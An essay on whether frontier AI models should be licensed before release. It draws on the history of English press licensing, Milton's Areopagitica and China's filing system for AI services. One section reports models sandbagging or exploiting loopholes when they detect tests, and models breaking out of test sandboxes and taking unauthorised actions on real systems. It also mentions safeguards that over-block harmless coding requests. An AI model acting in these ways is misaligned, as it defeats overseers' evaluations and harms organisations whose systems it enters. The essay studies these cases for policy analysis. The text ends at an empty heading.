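In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit works badly when the defendant could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Both problems could arise with frontier AI. If a company is worth $50 billion and its model contributes to $200 billion of damage, the last $150 billion gives it no extra financial reason to be careful. Victims might also struggle to prove which model an attacker used and that it made a difference.

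This premise does not apply to most of the harms Dickinson discusses, because the largest AI companies can afford to pay for them. It does apply to mass deaths and to damage larger than any company's assets. Supporters of licensing cannot use it to justify reviewing models for lesser harms.

### Whether tests find the danger in time

If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have found how to elicit it, or the model may have detected that it was being tested and underperformed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds it, which is a problem for any agency whose main job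 would be to certify that models are safe.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and often seem to overstate its usefulness. For example, an empty simulated office with no security staff may be easier to attack than a real one.

Timing is a separate problem, because the public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards on, when the institute published its Zero Energy results. The range had also taken five months to build, but after its first use it was of little use for comparing the most capable models, since it can't show which of two models that both solve it is more dangerous. A pre-release check may not need that much detail. If the legal question is only whether a model has crossed a threshold, a test that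 every dangerous model passes is good enough, provided somebody runs it before launch and the threshold is in the right place.

Testers also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them off shows what a thief or the user of an open-weight model could do, while testing with them on shows how the product most people will use behaves. On its own set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could require a similar refusal rate before release. But the model would still fail to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, although repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice.

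Some of the year's clearest evidence of danger came from tests that went wrong. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber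 attackers much more than defenders*, noted that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

Supporters of licensing can cite these cases as proof that models can hack real systems as well as simulated ones. But because all the intrusions happened during testing, the cases are a better argument for licensing development than for licensing release. A rule that required more tests would probably cause a few more accidents of this kind unless it also set standards for how to run the tests.

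The incidents also show how easily testers can overlook evidence they already hold. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,000 old transcripts, but that search missed a fourth, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, found no more incidents, and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. An agency with a 30-day deadline and a small staff would have trouble searching that many transcripts.

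### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple rule brings the premises together. A gate is worth having if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that a model is dangerous, q is the share of the harm that the gate prevents, L is the loss if a dangerous model is released with no gate, and C is the cost of delay. The review delays every model, so C falls on the harmless ones as well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one frontier model in 50 is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm, and that reviewing a model before release costs $300 million in delay. Without review, the expected loss per model is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Review is therefore worth its cost if it prevents more than 30% of the expected harm.

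Whether it does depends on two things. The tests have to catch the dangerous model, and the harm must not simply happen anyway through theft, through use inside the company or through another model that the gate doesn't cover. Suppose that the tests catch 80% of dangerous models. Then q is 0.8 multiplied by the share of the harm that would not happen anyway:

| Share of harm that would happen anyway | q | Expected loss prevented | Gain or loss after the $300 million cost |
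|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | $600 million | $300 million gain |
| 50% | 0.40 | $400 million | $100 million gain |
| 62.5% | 0.30 | $300 million | zero |
| 90% | 0.08 | $80 million | $220 million loss |

The model's danger and the quality of the tests are the same in every row. Only the number of alternatives attackers have changes, and as it rises, the gate goes from clearly worthwhile to clearly wasteful.

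Britain's experience in the autumn of 2026 suggests that attackers have plenty of other models to use for ordinary hacking. As late as September, officials had not seen attacks rise in step with AI capabilities. By 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen an increase across several sectors since September. The attackers were using software that lets an AI model carry out an intrusion, often with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers. Stopping the next frontier model before release would have done little about the open models. It might do much more about attacks that only a model like Astra can carry out, for as long as the cheaper models remain behind.

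Something similar is true of biology. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international review, 23% of the highest-performing specialised biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. The licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow tools like these, so an expert could use one that had never gone through licensing. A novice might still need a general-purpose model to explain what to do with the tool, and for novices q could be fairly high.

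People who worry most about pandemics tend to be less interested in q because, when the expected harm is large enough, even a weak gate is worth the money. If L is $5 trillion and p is one in 1,000, the gate has to prevent only 6% of the harm to be worth $300 million. But if p is one in 100,000, even a perfect gate isn't worth that much. Nobody can currently measure p well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The rule can't resolve that dilemma, but it does show which guess someone's conclusion depends on.

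### Defenders and the case for resilience

Part of C falls on the people who protect computers. In early November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. If a gate keeps a better model from defenders for a month, some repairs come a month later, and attackers with other tools can use the extra time.

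Sexton would answer this objection by releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did much the same when it gave Mythos to selected organisations. The delay then gives those defenders a head start, and there is a good argument that they need one. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. But a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not count as a trusted defender, and would then face the delay without getting the head start.

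The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that governments should put resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, ahead of restricting who can have powerful AI. In their view, a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one because it lacks the context. A salesperson and a fraudster might both ask for a persuasive business email. Narayanan and Kapoor see better defences where attacks arrive, in email filters and up-to-date software. They also think restrictions are hard to enforce as the knowledge needed to build models spreads. They add that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else badly prepared when one fails.

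This view fits well with the NCSC's findings that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks was new, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. But organisations have long known about good practice and have often not followed it. Horne described the weaknesses as ones that people had "tolerated for far too long". There is also no obvious equivalent of a software update for a new pathogen. Vaccines, better ventilation and disease surveillance all help, but they take months or years to put in place.

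Narayanan and Kapoor worked on the 2026 international review, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as one of its writers. The review treats resilience as one of several layers, needed because the others will sometimes fail. That seems right, and the cost rule offers a way to combine resilience with restriction. Better defences reduce L. If they halved the loss in the example to $25 billion, the gate would have to prevent 60% of the harm instead of 30%, so every improvement in resilience makes the gate harder to justify. Until those improvements arrive, the gate may be worth having because it allows time to make them. This supports a temporary gate more than a permanent one, and Sexton also wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit.

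### The Crown's safety case

Charles II's government made a similar safety argument for press licensing. In May 1662, while the licensing bill was in committee, his Secretary of State, Sir William Morice, brought the Commons a message from the King. In it, the King blamed the liberty of the press for the rebellion and "the Schisms in the Church", and said that only the bill settling the kingdom's armed forces mattered more for securing the peace. The Commons ordered the committee to sit every day until it had finished.

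The Crown had some reason to want control over printed works before publication. The civil war had been a catastrophe, and the Crown thought its other powers were insufficient. It could arrest people who wrote or printed seditious works, it had a new Treason Act that covered printed as well as spoken words, and in 1660 it had banned all news outside two approved newsbooks. Deazley explains that these measures either banned certain material outright or punished it after publication, and that the desire for fuller control beforehand led to the Licensing Act.

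The weak point was the claim that a free press had caused the conflict. The Scots took up arms against Charles I in 1639, while the strict decree of 1637 was in force in England. Parliament then abolished Star Chamber during its quarrel with the King, so the free press of the 1640s was partly a result of the conflict that Charles II blamed it for. Pamphlets may well have made the war more likely or more bitter. But an examiner in 1662 could not test a manuscript to find out whether it would start a rebellion, and the Crown had a strong incentive to believe that its critics were dangerous.

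The dissident printers who petitioned for their own company in 1660 called it "the only means" of preventing the seditious books that had "fomented the late troubles". Their quarrel was with the booksellers, and public safety was a convenient reason to give. When an AI company supports pre-release approval on safety grounds, its motives don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to ask for independent evidence. In 1695 the Commons told the Lords that the Licensing Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made", and that the common law could punish seditious writers.

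### Harm by persuasion and harm by capability

The most important difference between the King's argument and the modern one is how the harm happens. A seditious pamphlet does harm by persuading people. Someone has to read it, believe it and decide to act, and others can answer it in the meantime. A model that helps someone make a weapon supplies a capability to a person who already wants to do harm, so replying to its instructions, however well, would be useless.

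In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon based a principle on roughly this distinction. He argued that a government may not suppress expression merely because it leads people to think a harmful act is worth doing. A leaflet with a simple recipe for nerve gas is different, because it gives people the means. The distinction also affects what an examiner has to judge. The AI Security Institute could see whether a model had broken into the network without judging the model's politics, whereas a licenser who decided that a book would stir up rebellion was partly judging whether its complaints were convincing.

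The line between a dangerous capability and persuasion is not always clear. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed "highly persuasive, individually tailored" disinformation as a dangerous capability, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. A machine that produces such material gives a propagandist a new capability, but the voters who read it can still reject it, as they can other persuasion. The evidence so far does not suggest that they are helpless. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-written content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and that its use for manipulation in the real world is not yet widespread. A propagandist therefore seems to gain mainly by producing more of it at less cost.

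Hacking can also depend on persuasion, as when a hacker uses an email to trick an employee into giving up a password. And a book printed in 1662 could supply a capability, for example if rebels learned from it where the King's troops were weakest. In the summer's test accidents, Claude broke into three organisations' systems itself, without persuading anyone or equipping an attacker. A book cannot act without a reader, so press licensing offers almost no guidance about this kind of harm.

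If pre-release licensing covered only models that act on their own or help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, its purpose would have little in common with the King's purpose in licensing books. Adding persuasive disinformation would make the two purposes much more alike, because an official would again have to decide which arguments the public could safely read.

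## How press licensers examined books and how much they suppressed

Under the 1637 decree, a licenser had to approve everything in a book before a printer could lawfully start on it. The text in Rushworth lists titles, epistles, prefaces, proems, preambles, introductions, tables and dedications along with the book itself. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, explains the list as a way to stop printers from hiding questionable material outside the main text. Licensers read some books carefully and others barely, and a great many never reached them. Historians still disagree about how much licensing kept from readers.

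### From manuscript to licence

The applicant brought two handwritten copies to the official responsible for the subject. The judges, ministers and bishops who licensed books could appoint others to read them, and the bishops used their chaplains. Harvey sees the division by subject as a way to find licensers who knew something about the books. That makes sense for law and heraldry, but less for medicine, philosophy and poetry, which in London all went to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London.

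A licenser could approve a manuscript, refuse it or strike out passages. Nobody knows how many manuscripts licensers altered instead of suppressing, a question Robertson (2009) raises in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*.

A licenser who approved a book signed a certificate on the manuscript. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* kept the 1637 wording almost unchanged, requiring him to certify that nothing in the book offended against the Church, good morals or "the State or Government of this Realme". The certificate could also vary as "the nature and subject of the Worke" required. This seems to have let licensers adapt the test to the book, and applicants had no way to know the test's limits. Deazley notes that Elizabethan licensing had mostly concerned religion, and that under the Stuarts it spread to politics, morals and culture.

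The 1637 decree had the licenser keep one copy so that he could check that nobody had changed the text after he signed it. The printer had to print the licence and the licenser's name at the front of the book. Reprints needed a new licence because publishers had been adding objectionable material to new editions of approved books. A regulator could make a similar check on an AI model by storing a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, a short code that changes if the file does, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the file the company releases.

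The licensers' method was older than the printing press. In 1407 a Church synod at Oxford ruled that a university, or at least twelve people chosen for the task, must examine theological works. The stationers then copied the approved text, and the university locked the original in a chest. Harvey argues that Tudor and Stuart governments applied this procedure, which suited a trade that copied books by hand, to a machine that could produce copies far faster. He considers this the basic reason their controls failed.

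On 31 December 1632, William Haywood, a chaplain to the Bishop of London, signed a certificate approving a book on truth by Lord Herbert of Cherbury. He wrote that he had read it through and found "nothing contrary to morals or to the truth of the Faith" (translated in Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*). He also recorded that 227 pages were already in print and about 17 were still in manuscript. Liberty Fund assumes in a note that Haywood had given permission earlier and wrote the certificate as a formality. If he hadn't, the printer had printed nearly all of the book before anyone approved it.

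Haywood said he had read the whole book, but Thomas Buckner, one of the Archbishop of Canterbury's chaplains, read only sixty pages of *Histrio-mastix*, an attack on the theatre by the lawyer William Prynne, before licensing it. The book led to one of the most notorious trials of the century, and Buckner was fined £50 for his carelessness. Harvey also cites the historian Cyndia Clegg's view that licensers could not always be sure what to approve, especially when a book fell outside their own field.

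Buckner could have read the whole book before licensing it, but an examiner cannot check everything an AI model might do. An honest certificate for a model could therefore list the tests and their results, but could not promise that the model contained nothing dangerous. A law that copied the wording of 1662 would require the examiner to make that promise without being able to know whether it was true.

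### How many books got approval

Elizabeth I's Injunctions required approval before printing from 1559, but hardly anyone obtained it for the next two decades. The bibliographer W. W. Greg, whom Deazley quotes, found about fifty licences among the 1,600 entries in the Stationers' Register from 1557 to 1571, or about 3 per cent. The earliest dates from 1560–61. All but two came from the Bishop of London or the Archbishop of Canterbury.

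Church approval appears in 3 per cent of Register entries from the 1560s, 7 per cent from the 1570s and 42 per cent from the 1580s, according to Clegg's figures, which are also in Deazley. The Star Chamber decree of 1586 presumably caused some of the increase.

Even 42 per cent probably overstates the share of books that had approval. Clegg estimates that printers entered fewer than 60 per cent of their books in the Register in the 1580s. If 42 per cent of those entries had approval, approved entries made up at most about a quarter of the books printed. The true share could be higher, because some unregistered books may also have had approval.

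Clegg attributes the low numbers to the Stationers' belief that only religious, political and foreign books needed approval, rather than to widespread disobedience. Of the books approved in the 1560s, 72 per cent dealt with religion or politics, and most of the others were in foreign languages or were translations of recent Continental authors. In the 1570s the religious and political share was 60 per cent. The Stationers had narrowed the rule themselves, and officials seem to have tolerated this for years.

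The American order of June 2026 similarly lets a developer decide whether to ask if its model is covered. The Stationers' version worked fairly well because a bookseller could usually tell a sermon from a ballad, but a developer may not know that its model is dangerous until somebody has tested it.

Harvey reports that only about a third of books in the 1630s, when licensing was at its strictest, carried an imprimatur, the printed notice of a licenser's approval. In January 1632 the Stationers' Company ordered its members to print the licence in any book licensed by the Bishop of London. But a missing imprimatur does not prove that a book was unlicensed. Robertson stresses that many licensed books did not print their licences, and that stationers often skipped the Register to save a fourpenny fee. At least 148 books from 1676 alone carry genuine licences but do not appear in the Register.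 Nobody can now work out how many books were unlicensed.

The licensing requirement may not have mattered much to most printers. The historian Michael Treadwell found, and Robertson agrees, that the government seems never to have brought charges over a book that was merely unlicensed while the 1662 Act was in force. It charged people whose books it considered seditious, and cited the missing licence because that was easy to prove. This was efficient, as Robertson says, but because many people broke the rule, officials could also choose freely whom to punish.

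### The dispute over scale

The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie thought that press controls had almost no effect, and concluded that fear of prosecution had "virtually no impact" on the London book trade's economy. He started with the 75,285 titles and editions known from the trade between 1641 and 1700, excluding newspapers and other serials. Assuming that about a quarter of what was printed had since disappeared, he estimated the original total at roughly 100,000. He then looked for every book mentioned in the journals of both Houses of Parliament, the domestic state papers and the court books of the Stationers' Company. He found about 800, of which 400 were innocent and 400 in some way suspect. The suspect books made up 0.4 per cent of the trade's output, and only a tiny fraction of them led to a charge.

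Robertson objects to several steps in this calculation. McKenzie allowed for lost books but not for lost records, although official papers often existed in a single copy and the Stationers' own charter burned in the Great Fire of 1666. Many surviving records mention the seizure of "scandalous and seditious" books without naming or counting them. McKenzie started from incomplete indexes to the journals and state papers, and he left out other sources, including trial reports. When the radical John Lilburne stood trial in 1649, the prosecution cited three of his pamphlets that appear in none of McKenzie's records.

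Another problem is that McKenzie counted every edition in his total of books produced but apparently not in his total of suspect books. *Eikon Basilike*, a book of prayers and reflections published under Charles I's name after his execution, appears once in the Commons journals. Printers in England produced 38 editions of it in 1649 alone, or about 48 with adaptations and extracts, and Parliament had ordered the seizure of all of them. Counting them would raise McKenzie's total of 400 suspect books by more than a tenth.

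Robertson searched a much wider range of records and counted at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions for the same sixty years, again excluding serials. He compared these with 90,607 surviving titles from Britain and its North American colonies and put the proportion at 2.75 per cent, about seven times McKenzie's figure.

His printed calculation does not quite produce that result. He multiplies both numbers by 4/3 to allow for the loss of a quarter of the records and a quarter of the books, but he starts from 2,300 suspect works instead of 2,500.

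| Calculation | Suspect works | Works published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie | 400 | 100,000 | 0.40% |
| Robertson, surviving works only | 2,500 | 90,607 | 2.76% |
| Robertson's printed working (from 2,300) | 3,067 | 120,809 | 2.54% |
| The same working from 2,500 | 3,333 | 120,809 | 2.76% |

The slip makes little difference to his argument, since either figure is more than six times McKenzie's. Multiplying both numbers by 4/3 doesn't change the share, because the factor cancels out. The share would change if records had been lost at a higher rate than books. If half the records but only a quarter of the books had been lost, it would be about 4.1 per cent.

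Robertson's count seems better because he looked in more places and treated editions consistently. But both men counted books that officials suspected, not books that readers couldn't get, and most of these works had already reached print. England also had no licensing law for about a quarter of those sixty years, so the percentages reflect government hostility to books in general more than the work of licensers.

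Total output is also a doubtful basis for comparison, because it includes almanacs, schoolbooks and other works that no government wanted to stop. The share of political and religious works that got into trouble with the authorities must have been higher than 2.8 per cent, perhaps much higher. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II appointed Surveyor of the press, claimed in 1670 to have suppressed more than 600 kinds of seditious pamphlet since taking office. Robertson points out that even if L'Estrange had doubled the true number, 300 would still be three-quarters of McKenzie's total for six decades.

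Percentages would be even less useful for AI. Only a few companies release frontier models, and in June 2026 the American government restricted three of them, Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. Judging what was lost would require knowing what people would have done with those models, which can't be learned from a count of restricted models.

### Books that left no record

Both counts include only books whose titles someone recorded. Sir Robert Filmer wrote *Patriarcha* for Charles I, and Thomas Hobbes wrote *Behemoth*, a history of the civil war, for Charles II. According to Robertson, each king blocked the book written for him, and neither work appeared in the official records for decades. Both were eventually published, *Behemoth* illegally. They are known today because the manuscripts survived and the authors were famous. If a licenser rejected an obscure author's manuscript without recording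 the decision, neither count would include it.

Nobody could count the books that people decided not to write. In 1639 the retired diplomat Sir Henry Wotton ended a letter to his nephew by saying that he lived so close to the Star Chamber that "my pen shakes in my hand". He had reason to be nervous even in a private letter, because the government could open the post. His letter is the kind of evidence that McKenzie's method could not detect, although one example does not show how many authors gave up.

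Five years earlier, Star Chamber had tried Prynne for *Histrio-mastix* and sentenced him to stand in the pillory, lose both ears, leave the legal profession and pay an enormous fine. Buckner had licensed the book, as the rules required, but the licence did not protect Prynne from a charge of seditious libel. A cautious author therefore had to satisfy the licenser and also guess what a court might later read into the text.

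How much this frightened other writers depends partly on how they saw the trial. Clegg describes historians' disagreement about that in *Press Censorship in Caroline England*. Kevin Sharpe holds that the trial attracted little public attention or sympathy at the time and that later historians made it famous. David Cressy finds that some observers were delighted and others appalled, and that the punishment went far beyond anything earlier courts had done. If Sharpe is right, the trial can't have deterred many people. It did not deter Prynne, who was back in Star Chamber in 1637 for writing against the Church.

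Some writers kept writing but became harder to understand. L'Estrange, who spent years hunting for sedition, said that people who write in fear of the law have to hide their meaning "under Ambiguities, and Hints". In 1651 the royalist poet Thomas Stanley had a character envy grasshoppers because they were allowed to sing, while people could not even whisper their thoughts. Robertson argues that the proper test of censorship's effect is how many books, and of what kinds, would have appeared without it, and he points to the growth in output after licensing ended in 1695.

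Punishment after publication also caused this fear. Prynne's book was licensed, but he was still punished for it, under a law that outlived the licensing system. Anyone who proposes to replace licensing with punishment has to expect some self-censorship too, and severe punishment could cause more of it than mild licensing.

AI companies can censor themselves in similar ways, by dropping a project, delaying a release or making a product more restrictive than it needs to be. A safety law is meant to cause some of this, such as when a company decides not to build a tool for making pathogens. But the new safeguard that Anthropic built after the June directive also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A record of models approved and refused would list Fable as approved and would not include those blocked requests.

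### Milton's case against licensing

Parliament restored licensing by an order of 14 June 1643. It conceded in the order's opening, reproduced in Fordham University's *Order Of The Long Parliament For The Regulating Of Printing*, that earlier orders had "taken little or no effect", despite the Stationers' diligence. Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica* recounts that under the new rules, church authorities made sure the poet John Milton could not get a licence for an essay defending divorce. He responded with an unlicensed pamphlet against licensing, *Areopagitica* (1644). In it he attacked only the requirement for approval before printing, and said he would leave alone the part of the order that protected each owner's right to his copy.

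Milton accepted that books could do harm. He wrote that the state should watch them and "confine, imprison, and do sharpest justice on them as malefactors", and he thought a harmful book could justly be burned or sunk in the sea. But he objected to making books pass a judge before publication.

Milton begins by tracing licensing to the Inquisition and the popes. He says that no ancient state had used it, nor had any Protestant state abroad. He admits that bad people can invent a good thing, so he asks his readers only to be suspicious until he has examined licensing on its merits. This was a clever way to address a Parliament that had just got rid of the bishops, but it proves little, since who first thought of licensing doesn't determine whether an AI licensing law would be good or bad.

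His central argument is about truth. It goes roughly like this:

1. People have found only part of the truth and are still looking for the rest.
2. A new truth often looks less plausible at first than a familiar error.
3. A licenser who judges by accepted opinion is therefore likely to forbid true books along with false ones.
4. False books do less harm than people fear, because a sensible reader learns by seeing errors and refuting them, and truth wins when both sides can speak.
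5. Licensing therefore loses more truth than it saves.

Milton's argument depends most on its fourth premise, that truth wins in open debate. "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" he asks. But rumours and false doctrines sometimes win for generations, and Milton himself complains that custom and prejudice make people reject new truths. He could still be right that licensing makes this worse, and his argument needs only that weaker claim. He adds that beliefs decay when nobody challenges them, and he calls someone who believes a true doctrine only because his pastor said so "a heretic in the truth".

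Milton wanted toleration for Protestants who differed from one another on lesser points. Near the end of *Areopagitica*, he excludes "popery, and open superstition" because, he says, it destroys all other religions and civil governments. He thought it should itself be rooted out, once every charitable means of winning over its followers had been tried. He also thought no law could permit what was absolutely impious or evil.

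This exception does not fit well with the rest of the pamphlet. Earlier, Milton had doubted that any Catholic book in English had ever led an ignorant reader astray without a priest to explain it. If truth beats falsehood in open argument, Catholic books should be the easiest to defeat. Dobranski's *Principle and Politics* examines the tension between Milton's broad appeals for liberty and the circumstances he was responding to. Milton was addressing a Protestant Parliament in the middle of a civil war, which was a poor occasion to defend Catholicism. His stated reason is also close to the Crown's reason for controlling the press, which was that some opinions would bring down the state. He does not say whether a licenser should stop Catholic books or whether courts should deal with them afterwards.

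Milton also argues that licensing cannot work. A royalist newsbook attacking Parliament came out every week despite the order, and he had seen the sheets still wet from the press. For licensing to work, officials would have to list and ban everything already printed, inspect every imported book and cut the bad parts out of useful ones. Even then, people would pick up bad ideas from songs, conversation and company. He compares the licensers to a man who tried to keep crows in his park by shutting the gate. He adds that suppression makes a book more attractive, and the later price of Hobbes's *Leviathan* supports him. In 1668, when the bishops would not allow a reprint, the diarist Samuel Pepys had to pay 24 shillings for a second-hand copy of the book, which used to cost eight.

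Milton argues last that an examiner who decides which books may be published must be unusually learned and judicious, or he will make serious mistakes. But a person like that would hate spending his life reading bad manuscripts in poor handwriting. The current licensers were already making excuses to the authors who kept coming to see them. Able people would refuse the job, and Parliament would end up with licensers who were "either ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Buckner and his sixty pages fit this prediction fairly well, although he came earlier and worked for the bishops. Milton adds that even a good licenser is instructed to pass only what people already accept, and that his successor may be worse.

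### What carries over to AI

The premises about truth are that human knowledge is incomplete, that new truths look strange, that readers benefit from encountering errors, and that truth wins an open contest. They have almost no force when applied to a test of hacking or weapons ability, because they concern statements and such a test examines none. They would matter if a licence depended on a model's output about religion or politics.

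Milton's related remark that a law is frivolous if it restrains things that work "uncertainly and yet equally" towards good and evil applies better to AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Whether models help both sides equally is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology. Whether his point about the park gate applies depends on how many other models attackers can use.

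The premises about the examiner carry over to AI licensing much more easily, because they don't involve truth or religion. They apply to anyone with the power to stop something before the public sees it.

- **Mistakes.** An AI examiner will sometimes pass a dangerous model and sometimes hold back a harmless one. But other people can often check the work, as Anthropic did when it tried the technique from Amazon's report on weaker models. An author in 1644 had no comparable way to show that a chaplain was wrong about his theology. This protection disappears if the government keeps its tests and thresholds secret, as it did with the August framework.
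- **Finding good people.** Testing a frontier model is more interesting than reading bad sermons, so Milton's argument from boredom is weaker. Pay may have the same effect, since the people who are best at testing these models could usually earn more by building them. Software helps, because it can run the same test on every new model, though somebody has to keep inventing harder tests.
- **Caution.** Milton's licenser was safest when he passed only familiar opinions. An AI official who clears a model that later helps an attacker can expect public blame, while the people who lose from an unnecessary delay may never know about it. That pushes the official towards delay whatever the evidence says.
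- **Changes after approval.** Milton complained that good authors keep thinking of improvements while a book is in the press, perhaps a dozen times in one book. Each time the author had to find the same licenser again while the press stood idle, or else publish a worse book. AI companies revise their products all the time, and some of the changes are safety repairs. If every change needed a new licence, a company that had found a way to block an attack would have to leave the weaker version running while it waited.

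## Whether a safety test could become a test of opinions

A licensing law limited to dangerous capabilities would have little to do with opinions at first, but the AI examiner's job could grow over time, as the English licensers' job did when it spread from religion to politics. This might happen without any official ever asking for a change in what a model says.

### How a narrow gate could widen

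Suppose legislators concerned about hacking pass a statute that lets an agency hold back any model that "threatens national security". Those words also fit a model that repeats a hostile government's propaganda or talks young people out of joining the army, and a later official may read them that way. If the agency keeps its tests secret, companies can't tell whether it has adopted the wider reading. If it can also delay a release without giving reasons, the official can hold a model back by asking more questions and ordering more tests, without ever having to refuse it on political grounds.

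A company in this position has a strong reason to change its model in advance. It gains by removing an answer that might annoy the agency whenever

r × D > v

where r is how much the answer raises the chance of a delay, D is what the delay would cost, and v is what the answer is worth to the company. Take the same invented delay cost as before, $300 million. An answer that raises the chance of such a delay by one percentage point then has an expected cost of $3 million. Hardly any single answer about a minister's record earns a company that much, so the company takes it out. Users lose something, but the company feels their loss only if they leave for a rival, and its rivals face the same agency.

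Clear public criteria reduce r, because a company can see that the answer does not affect the test. A deadline and a duty to give reasons reduce D.

### China's approval system for public AI services

China already requires AI services offered to the public to follow rules on political content. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. The central clause, Article 4(1), requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with "false or harmful information" (reproduced in Zhang, 2024, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*).

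Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, not a licence. It applies to public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly any general chatbot. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a company must file a generative product's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, and file the service itself with the regulator's provincial office.

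For the second filing, the company submits a safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. The provincial office can also test the model before the case goes to Beijing. An app that calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration. Since 2024 such apps have had to display the model's name and filing number, much as English printers had to print the licence at the front of a book.

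The safety assessment follows a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard on broadly the same lines took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, and the first group, which is mostly political, repeats much of Article 4. It sets these minimum tests for a model's answers:

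- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the eight risks in the first group. Testers check at least 1,000 answers, and 90% must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300.

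The document also warns companies that people could use AI to make biological weapons or write malware, but it sets no pass mark for either.

These thresholds are public and exact, but companies still have to guess what will pass, because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the regulator's view of it. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The staff asked people at other companies and adjusted the model by guesswork. It passed the second time, and the process took months. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the expectation of AI licensing's critics that companies will adjust their models in advance.

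The system does approve many services. The regulator had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator added 48 in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) and another 72 in March and April. If the regulator removed none, the total had reached 868 by the end of April.

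Content control is evidently compatible with a large AI industry. But readers get less choice than they might expect from 868 approved chatbots that all avoid the same subjects. Zhang argues that licensing chatbots is unnecessary because competition among them and with other sources of information can deal with much of the bias and falsehood in their answers. Competition can do this only if the competitors are free to disagree. When every service must give acceptable answers to the same political questions, a user who switches services is unlikely to find out what the first one left out.

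China's rules are weaker evidence that a narrow safety test will become a test of opinions. They covered political content from the start, in a country that already censored its press and internet. They show what a licensing system with content control looks like, but not that a system designed to stop cyberattacks will come to control content.

### Political tests in American purchasing

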